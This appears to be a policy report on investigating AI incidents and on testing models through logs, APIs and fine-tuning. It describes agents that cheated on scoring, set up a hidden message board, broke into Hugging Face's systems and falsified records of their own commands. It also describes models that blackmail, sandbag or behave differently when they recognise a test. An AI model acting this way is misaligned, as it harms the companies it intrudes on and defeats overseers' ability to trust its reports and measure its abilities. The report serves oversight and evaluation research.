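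OpenAI had the right to redact everything except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. It also removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. The researchers state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI.

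### What the records established

The researchers relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. From these they could work out the order of the main events and that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board.

They could also see the reasons agents gave at the time. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the program that would score their test, or access to it. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents (an agent could give several reasons). These counts are rough because an AI model assigned the labels and the authors did not have time to check them carefully.

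A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The reasoning in this case is more credible than usual, because agents that tried to falsify the record of their actions made little effort to falsify their reasoning. They apparently didn't expect the scorer to read it.

The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own technical report, which came out on the same day, for what the company's staff knew before the attack. OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made some fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July,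 four days before the break-in. It connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after another alert.

No test of the model could have revealed what the on-call staff decided on 27 June. Responders had identified the message board by then, yet OpenAI says that in early July its existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for such incidents. OpenAI's account leaves unclear whether anyone had told those leaders, and only the alerts, tickets and staff messages from those days could show that. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company's report for including almost no verbatim reasoning from its models and none from its employees.

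### What the records could not settle

A log of a successful attack proves that the attack was possible. OpenAI's agents, running without the usual cyber classifiers, broke into a real company's systems, so OpenAI could not credibly claim that the agents as a group lacked the skill. It is less clear whether one agent could have done it alone, because the agents shared their discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent probably would not have.

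The logs are much less useful for judging the most the agents could have done. The agents never found a general way to trick the scorer during the period under investigation. But a large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, so nobody knows whether they would have succeeded with more time.

The records also do not provide a reliable rate for the behaviour. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents but redacted some of the figures, so readers cannot calculate even the share that joined the message board. That share would also apply only to this test. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way, and agents with solvable tasks might have cheated less.

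Wijk and colleagues conclude that the impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. To confirm this, someone would have to repeat the test with only solvable tasks and compare the results. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of the investigation report objected that the researchers apparently could not run such experiments. The experiments could still be possible, because OpenAI kept the internal model's weights in restricted storage.

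The day before the agreement, METR had called for a broader inquiry in a proposal for independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions would be what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' reasoning but not its origins in training.

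OpenAI also claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but this question was outside their remit. An investigator could partly check the claim by running the recorded transcripts through the classifiers, without access to the internal model. The result would still be uncertain, because agents whose first attempts failed might have tried something else.

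### Selected and missing records

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the researchers about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the researchers checked how complete this set was by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

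For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent in the test that had interacted with the board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. This time the researchers found the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. Parts of many transcripts are missing, so they estimate that the final data cover a little over 90% of activity on the board.

The researchers learned only on their last visit, from the larger set, that some agents had successfully falsified the record of their own commands. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified entries. The entries they found were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler cases.

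The researchers could make this check because the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. If OpenAI had supplied only the transcripts, they would have had no good way to tell that about 70% of the activity was missing.

Some records disappeared before the investigation began. Computer resets wiped part of the record of the agents' recent activity, and OpenAI told the researchers that replacing the compromised server on 6 July had erased the earlier message board. The researchers saw only one transcript from before that date. But OpenAI says in its own report that it preserved the old server's storage. Both statements could be true if the preserved copy still contains the messages, and a regulator could ask for that copy.

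### Using AI to read the evidence

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do much of the reading. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the researchers considered a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the time available.

Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous". Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies, but they were not confident they would have caught one.

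A regulator with the same logs would face the same problem, possibly without the developer's help. OpenAI helped the researchers by raising their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and switching off the cyber classifiers that had interfered with the analysis. Another developer's model might assess the agents less leniently, but the developer under investigation would object to sharing its confidential logs with a rival. A regulator could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own servers, if it had enough computing power.

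### What staff can add

The researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how OpenAI had put the datasets together. They could not have learned this from the transcripts. The conversations also produced evidence on questions outside the agreement. Several staff members said that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and one noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Neither statement establishes how common the behaviour is or what caused it, but a future investigator could investigate both further.

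Such interviews are voluntary, and the developer can restrict their use. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, one of its new embedded evaluators, lets OpenAI choose which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. The restriction protects OpenAI from careless remarks by individuals, but makes it harder to publish an employee's account that no document supports.

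### A forensic view of access

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) argues that what an investigator can access matters more than the type of AI system. It divides an investigation into four phases and describes what is possible in each at three levels of access. The paper uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and other records of a system in use, without the weights or training data. In model testing, the term usually means access through an API with extra information or controls.

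The last column places the Hugging Face investigation in their scheme.

| Phase | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data and logs | Logs, prompts and records of tool use | Inputs and outputs | Transcripts and message board, supplied by OpenAI |
| Preservation | Sign and copy weights and datasets | Copy logs and settings before they change | Save outputs, times and API version | Relied on OpenAI's copies |
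| Analysis | Trace behaviour to training; inspect activations | Compare logs; rerun the parts within reach | Probe the model or build a substitute | Compared logs; could not rerun the main model |
| Reporting | Causes that others can reproduce | Partial reconstruction and probable causes | Low-confidence findings on behaviour | Detailed reconstruction; "preliminary" answers |

The investigation was mostly grey-box, but the researchers had less than black-box access to the main model because they could not send it any prompts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real access is often fragmented like this. They illustrate their proposed scheme with an invented case, so the Hugging Face investigation is a useful check on it. The investigation's findings fit their expectation that logs allow a partial reconstruction, but they write little about a developer choosing which logs to hand over.

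The paper treats an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the developer's cooperation to get further. That is no longer quite right in the EU, where the Commission can demand records and access to the model. The paper's recommendation that investigators first collect whatever will disappear soonest, starting with the model's working memory, is sounder. Investigators can also record a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a file, to show later that the file hasn't been changed. A hash of the Hugging Face transcripts would not have exposed the agents' false entries, because the agents made those entries before anyone could have hashed the transcripts.

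### Records in the disputed case

If a developer claimed that its model could not break into a company's network, the developer's internal test records would be the most direct evidence of what its staff had tried, including how many attempts they made and when they gave up. One successful run would disprove the claim, but records of weak testing would not show what stronger testing would have found.

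If a regulator asks for "relevant" transcripts, the developer decides what is relevant, as OpenAI did at first. It would be safer to ask for the transcripts of every run of a named test between two dates, along with a separate record of how many runs there were, such as billing data or server logs. The regulator could also ask for the alerts and staff messages about those runs, and tell the developer early on to stop any automatic deletion. In the EU, a developer that passed off a selection as the full set in reply to an Article 91 request could be fined for giving misleading information.

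## What testing through an API can and cannot show

A regulator that finds weak testing in a developer's records can run stronger tests itself, but it needs at least API access to do so. It can use an API to prove that a model has an ability, though proving that the model lacks one is much harder.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

The developer's claim is false if the disputed model takes over the test network even once, provided the tester confirms from the logs that no human helped and that the model did not merely exploit a fault in the simulation. The tester still wouldn't know how often the model would succeed, or how it would do against a better-defended network.

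A run of failures supports a narrower conclusion, which is that this tester did not get the model to succeed with these prompts, tools and time limits. Part of the remaining doubt is statistical. If the model succeeds in a proportion p of attempts, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

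p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 10 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. After 60 failures in a row, it could still be about 5%, and it takes about 300 to lower that upper limit to 1%.

Even a 5% success rate may be enough for a patient attacker, who would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the tester's software blocks a tool that the attack requires, all 60 attempts fail for the same reason, and the last 59 add almost no information to the first.

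Testers cannot rule out that a better method would work, however many times they repeat a failed test. A million failures with a poor prompt would show only that the model almost never succeeds with that prompt. Another tester might succeed on the first day by giving the model more time or a better tool.

What a test result proves therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares an audit to a statistical test, in which the starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption. If the law presumes that the model cannot break into the network, 60 failed attempts do not rebut that presumption. If the law presumes that the model succeeds at least 5% of the time, the same 60 failures are just enough to rebut it, but only for the method the tester used.

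### What the API hides

Models fail some test questions because they refuse to answer them. A plain refusal is easy to spot, but a model may also refuse by giving a vague or incomplete answer, which an automatic scorer will record as a lack of skill. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, but ordinary API access does not include it.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that API testers cannot study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. If the model writes a working attack and a filter removes it, the tester sees only that the API returned no attack. The regulator would then attribute the safe result to the model instead of the filter.

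Changing the system prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that on three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third. A tester who used Grok through an API with a different system prompt could have missed all three.

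An ordinary API may also hide the model's reasoning, so testers cannot tell whether a wrong command came from a misunderstanding of the network or a deliberate failure.

Testers usually notice rate limits and account bans, so these are less misleading, but they still weaken the result. If the developer suspends the regulator's account after 40 failed attempts, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The regulator could open new accounts, but the same attack prompts might get those suspended too.

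Testers may not notice if the developer updates the model halfway through the tests, so that the first 30 attempts and the last 30 test different versions. The developer may also replace the model soon after testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a tested version after its replacement, so that others can repeat the tests.

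### Which model is answering?

A regulator also needs to know that the model it tests is the one the public gets. Asking the model what it is doesn't settle this. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues gave three models a system prompt saying they were Llama, made by Meta, and all three became much less reliable at identifying themselves. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues ran two models on their own machines and sent the same 100 prompts to commercial APIs offering those models. The outputs never matched exactly, even with randomness switched off.

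Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole sets of answers instead. In their basic design, the tester sends 25 prompts to the API and to a trusted reference copy of the model, and collects an average of 10 answers per prompt from each. The tester then measures how similar any two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token, and calculates:

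distance = average similarity within the API's answers + average similarity within the reference answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sources run the same model, the distance between their two sets of answers should be close to zero. To find out how large it could get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate the distance each time.

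In simulations, this test typically caught an altered model about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). The alterations included watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save computing power. The test nearly always caught a model being replaced with a different one, but the rate was only about 75% when the two were close relatives from Meta's Llama family.

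Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses through which a company serves a model) that offered Llama models in summer 2024. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Different software or lower numerical precision can also change a model's answers, so a failed test does not prove fraud.

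A provider can evade the test by mixing models. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that answered some requests with a quantized version of the model. When that version supplied 20% of the answers, the test caught the substitution about 5% of the time, which is how often it is designed to flag an honest provider by mistake.

Later tests are designed to detect such mixtures. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks the API's answers against answers from a reference model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, such as temperature (how random the answers are), but these tend to shift all the answers together. API-TAIL adjusts for that shift, then counts the answers that still look out of place.

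With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time across 26 endpoints serving a Qwen or Gemma model. When a substitute model supplied 10% of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The company adapted the two older tests to allow for the same range of honest settings, but neither detected any 10% substitution on short answers.

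The method performed worst in the test closest to a regulator's problem, where the substitute was the previous Qwen release, running on the developer's own platform and answering ordinary requests. It never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. A developer that quietly served an older version might escape detection. The figures come from the company that designed the method, and the simulated providers were not trying to evade it.

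These tests all need a trusted reference. *API-TAIL* requires the advertised model's weights, which are public for Qwen and Gemma but not for the leading closed models. The test by Gao and colleagues needs only the model's answers, so a regulator could compare the endpoint that the developer set up for the evaluation with ordinary accounts bought under other names. Both would need the same safeguards and system prompt, because the test would also flag differences in either. The regulator might therefore need two endpoints from the developer, one identical to the public product and one with the safeguards off.

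The developer could still recognise the test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. Fresh prompts that resemble normal traffic would make this harder. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware that can certify which code and weights are running a more reliable solution. In their trial with a small model, the hardware reduced throughput by less than 3% when the system handled 64 requests at once. But the developer must install it, someone must check that the certified weights are the right ones, and everyone must trust the chip maker.

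A regulator should also avoid buying access from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 endpoints from three resellers that claimed to offer well-known models, and 11 failed a test that identifies models by their answers. On medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. The findings do not concern the developers' own APIs. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an endpoint that passes a check may later serve a different model.

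Detecting that a closed model has changed is easier than establishing which model it is, because the API's earlier answers can serve as the reference. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send a single letter, "x", ask for one token in reply and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They then test whether the average probabilities have shifted. In experiments on five small open models, the method could detect changes as slight as one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

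Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or only its software or hardware. Their method also needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for users without special access. For a regulator, the simplest solution is to demand token probabilities and use Chauvin and colleagues' method before, during and after its tests.

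### Models that recognise a test

Even if the API serves the model the regulator asked for, that model may behave differently when it recognises a test. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models were better at spotting tests when the material showed an AI agent at work, as a network intrusion test would, than when it came from a chat.

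A model's recognition that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a chance to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. The model did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the restraint, since something else in those runs might explain both. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research provided stronger evidence by altering how aware models were of being tested. Covert actions became less frequent when the models were more aware, and more frequent when they were less aware.

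By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was undermining real evaluations. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported two cases in which the same model worked out which web research test it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers.

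Most of these results concern misbehaviour, so they do not show that models commonly hide a skill when they recognise a test. But a tester who sees only the final answers cannot rule this out, and repeating the test will not help if the model recognises it every time. More realistic tests might help, though they can carry the same risks that AISI encountered in its July tests.

### Is API access enough?

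When Casper and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, outside testers of the leading closed models had mostly received only black-box access, as far as the public knew. Companies had also lobbied for limits on access. In 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated.

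Casper and colleagues' main objection to testing through an API was that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a model will behave. Testers try only the inputs they think of, and a developer that knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. When testers do find a failure, they learn little about its cause. Casper and colleagues wanted testers to be able to examine and fine-tune the model and to see how the developer had built it.

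EU law has since moved closer to their position by letting the Commission demand a model's weights. Their argument about finite queries still holds. It also applies to deeper access, as they partly acknowledged, because researchers could not yet thoroughly explain what happens inside a large model.

Cen and Alur made the case for API access later in 2024. They compared testing through an API to crash-testing a car. In the same comparison, access to the weights also lets the tester inspect every part. They argued that training data and source code are less conclusive because the same data or training method can produce models that behave very differently. With an API, the tester examines the model that people will use, and the developer reveals little of its technology. The same test also works on the next model, even if its design has changed.

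The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Cen and Alur called black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit and accepted that some audits need more. Cen and two colleagues have since measured the extent to which extra data and computing power can make up for shallower access (Goyal and colleagues).

Black-box test results can differ from how a system behaves in practice, because a model may respond differently when it detects a test, or a developer may send test prompts to a different version. Cen and Alur's claim that these results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice has therefore not held up.

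API testing is most useful when the regulator wants to know what customers can obtain. If the developer of the disputed model claimed that its safeguards stop anyone from using it to break into networks, the regulator would learn more by attacking the public product through ordinary paid accounts than by examining the weights, which would not show whether a separate classifier blocks the attack. A single verified intrusion would disprove the claim, and other testers could easily repeat the attack, at least until the developer fixed the weakness.

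## What fine-tuning access adds

When a model keeps failing a task through an API, a small amount of fine-tuning may bring out an ability that no known prompt does. But fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, so success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret than success from prompting alone.

### How training draws out an ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well with the prompts it receives, and possesses it if it would do the task well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For a translation task, it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

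If a model answers badly unless the input has a particular feature, a tester who can only write prompts has to guess that feature, which could be almost anything. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can make good answers more likely even if the tester never finds out why the model was giving bad ones.

In supervised fine-tuning, the tester provides demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task done well. The training program calculates how probable the model finds each token of a demonstration, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

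loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

The loss falls as the model gives the demonstrated tokens higher probabilities. To test the claim that a model cannot break into a company's network, a tester could use a complete record of an expert's commands during an intrusion as a demonstration.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score attempts. The model tries the task many times, and the program makes the steps in its better attempts more likely. This suits network intrusion, because a simulation can record automatically how far the attacker got. In one common method, called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives an "advantage":

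advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The successful attempt has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training reinforces the successful approach. If all eight fail, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

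### Recovering an ability known to be there

To measure how well these methods work, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they can verify. Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They tried to recover the ability without the password, then compared the result with the model's performance with the password.

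The experiments used open models of about 7 billion parameters and covered coding, mathematics, explaining bugs and multiple-choice questions. When the answers were long, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed well below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so a poor result would have been weaker evidence that Claude 3 lacked those abilities than it seemed.

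Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining bugs. It recovered less in mathematics, where the locked model started at such a low level that it rarely produced a correct answer for the training to reinforce.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), testing them on password-locked models and on models with a more disruptive lock on their internal processing. According to a summary by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it for writing code. Le and colleagues have since matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models by editing activations, which requires deeper access. Supervised fine-tuning is still the most widely adopted approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability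 via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

### The auditing game

The researchers in these experiments knew that each model was hiding something, but a regulator would not know this. AISI therefore ran a blind test with partners from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, hid abilities. The other three were honest, though two of these had odd habits designed to attract suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were hiding abilities.

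In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar, which was not honest, fit to deploy. The team mainly looked for prompts that produced a surprising jump in performance. But some prompts, including irrelevant ones, also improved the honest models, and some honest models improved more than Cedar did.

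The team then received 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned models on a single worked example from a stronger model, and Cedar's scores rose so much that the team correctly identified it as withholding ability. The team still misjudged three of the five models, partly because it ran out of time to train any of them on hacking challenges, the only task on which Oak withheld ability. When the researchers trained Oak on these challenges after the game, its success rate rose by about 35 percentage points.

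Split among a team of three or four people, 80 hours is about three working days each, far less than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

Fine-tuning on one example recovered the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models. But the blue team, which had to detect the sandbagging, still lost because honest models sometimes improved too. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Their evidence is limited to one blue team, tasks with clear right answers, and two sandbagging models derived from the same Llama model.

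### Worst-case training, and how it can fail

Developers also use fine-tuning to estimate what an attacker could do with a model. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on biological threat tasks, with web browsing, and training on capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges.

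The trained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached that threshold even after this training. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI ran this test on its own model, though it asked outsiders to review the test. METR (2025) examined the method, starting from material that included an early draft of OpenAI's paper. It did not assess the model overall or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

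The test also relied on reinforcement learning, which can miss an ability that the model never shows. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) imitated OpenAI's biology test with the open model Qwen3-14B and a version they had trained to underperform in some contexts. The original model improved with reinforcement learning, so the procedure worked. The altered version became less accurate in the contexts where it was withholding ability, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

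Similar resistance appeared in programming. On one set of coding tasks, the altered model passed about 65% of tests normally and about 20% when withholding ability. Reinforcement learning did little to close this gap in the most resistant version. A regulator that used only reinforcement learning would have wrongly concluded that the model was a poor programmer.

Supervised fine-tuning recovered the ability in both cases. In the biology test, accuracy rose from 80% to 98% after 10 training steps. Coding took about 100 steps, using good examples selected from a smaller model's work. This is encouraging for regulators because demonstrations do not always have to come from someone more skilled than the model under test. But Jang and colleagues warn that complete, correct demonstrations may not be available for the most dangerous tasks.

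A regulator could combine the two methods by first training the model on a few demonstrations so that it begins to succeed, then continuing with reinforcement learning. In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, this combination often reached high performance in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone, even with demonstrations of middling quality.

### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

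If the disputed model broke into a test network after fine-tuning, its developer would probably object that the regulator had taught it to do so. This objection is strongest for a closed model that customers cannot train. If the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning, users can also train the model, so any ability it learns easily is part of the risk. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, so it did not need to determine whether fine-tuning had taught the model an ability or revealed one it already had.

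The auditing game offers useful evidence for closed models because the researchers knew which models were withholding ability. The table shows the improvement, in percentage points, after training on one worked example. The reference model was a small Llama model that the blue team knew to be honest.

| Model | Withheld ability on this test? | Subject of the example | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
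| Cedar | Yes | Science | Hacking challenges | 17 |
| Cedar | Yes | Science | Tic-tac-toe | 41 |
| Oak | Yes | Hacking | Hacking challenges | About 35 |
| Oak | Yes | Reasoning puzzles | Hacking challenges | 0 |
| Baobab | No | Science | Science | 10 |
| Reference model | No | Reasoning puzzles | Reasoning puzzles | 10 |
| Reference model | No | Coding | Reasoning puzzles | 10 |

One hacking example cannot contain the knowledge needed to solve dozens of different challenges, so a large gain from training on it suggests that the model already had most of that knowledge. But the example may also teach the model something useful, such as how to format its answers or use its tools. Honest models gained up to 10 points on science and reasoning this way. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 when the researchers supplied its password, so some of the training gain had another source.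 The blue team also picked the stage of training with the highest score, which would tend to exaggerate every gain.

A model's success after fine-tuning on a few examples proves little if one of them contains the whole answer. In the tic-tac-toe test, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on a full record of an attack on AISI's simulated corporate network could repeat the recorded steps if the regulator then tested it on that network. The demonstration should come from a different network with different weaknesses.

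Testing a model on held-out tasks, which were not part of its training, shows whether it has merely memorised answers. Jang and colleagues trained their model on one set of biology questions, and its performance also recovered on a separate virology test. But success on held-out tasks does not prove that the model had the ability before the training. A model trained on thousands of intrusions might learn from them how to attack unfamiliar networks. Success is therefore stronger evidence of an existing ability when the training was very short.

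Training Cedar on a science question improved its hacking, even though the question taught it nothing about breaking into computers. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that training taught the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that training a model in one subject could unlock its abilities in others, even when each subject was locked with its own password.

However, the honest reference model's score on reasoning puzzles rose just as much after training on a coding example as after training on a reasoning puzzle. A gain from unrelated data therefore suggests that testers had not fully drawn out the model's ability, but not that the model was sandbagging. A lack of improvement is even weaker evidence of whether a model is sandbagging, because Oak withheld ability only on hacking, and training it on reasoning puzzles left its hacking score unchanged.

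The regulator can also train a weaker model, which it knows cannot break into networks, on the same examples. If the weaker model starts succeeding too, the training probably taught the skill. If it barely improves, the disputed model probably had some of the skill already, although a more capable model may learn more from the same examples.

The best comparison would be a model of similar general ability that has no skill at intrusion, but a regulator will rarely have one. The blue team's reference model had 8 billion parameters, while Cedar and Oak had 70 billion. An older model from the same developer might be closer in size, but if the developer's training methods caused the sandbagging, the older model might sandbag too.

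Together, these controls can make the objection hard to sustain. Suppose the regulator trained the disputed model on one attack, then tested it on five new networks, and it gained control of three. If a comparison model barely improved after the same training, the developer would have to explain why one example helped the disputed model so much more. If the disputed model succeeded only after training on thousands of examples, the regulator could safely conclude only that it can learn to break into networks.

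None of the controls shows whether the model failed before fine-tuning because of poor prompts or sandbagging. The regulator does not need to know the cause to disprove the claim that the model lacks the ability, but it would need to know before accusing the developer of hiding that ability.

If the model still fails after training, that is better evidence of inability than failed prompts, but it is not conclusive. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for other reasons. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test models whose developers had deliberately made them resist fine-tuning.

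### Through the developer's interface or with the weights

Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning in their description of grey-box access. A developer that sells fine-tuning may screen customers' training data for harmful content, and a filter would probably reject a detailed record of a network intrusion. The tester would then have to use harmless examples, and such examples did nothing to bring out Oak's hacking ability. The developer might also screen the finished model and refuse to let the tester use it.

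A commercial service may also restrict the fine-tuning method. If it offers only supervised fine-tuning, a tester without good demonstrations cannot try reinforcement learning. The service may also limit the number of training rounds or keep only the final version, whereas the blue team compared versions from different stages of training.

When the developer runs the training, the tester also has to trust the developer to use the data as supplied. The tester could add a few examples that teach a harmless invented fact, then ask the trained model about it. A correct answer would confirm that some training took place, but not that the developer had used the intrusion examples. The developer could also learn from the intrusion examples what the regulator planned to test.

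A tester with the weights can avoid these problems by choosing the training method, saving every version and running the controls in private. But the tester needs enough computing power and must protect a model trained to attack networks. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the training data and the methods for bypassing safeguards could help attackers if they leaked.

As a compromise, the developer could run the tester's fine-tuning on its own servers with the filters off. It is unclear how far EU law covers fine-tuning, so the regulator might need the developer's agreement for this.

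### What a helpful-only version can show

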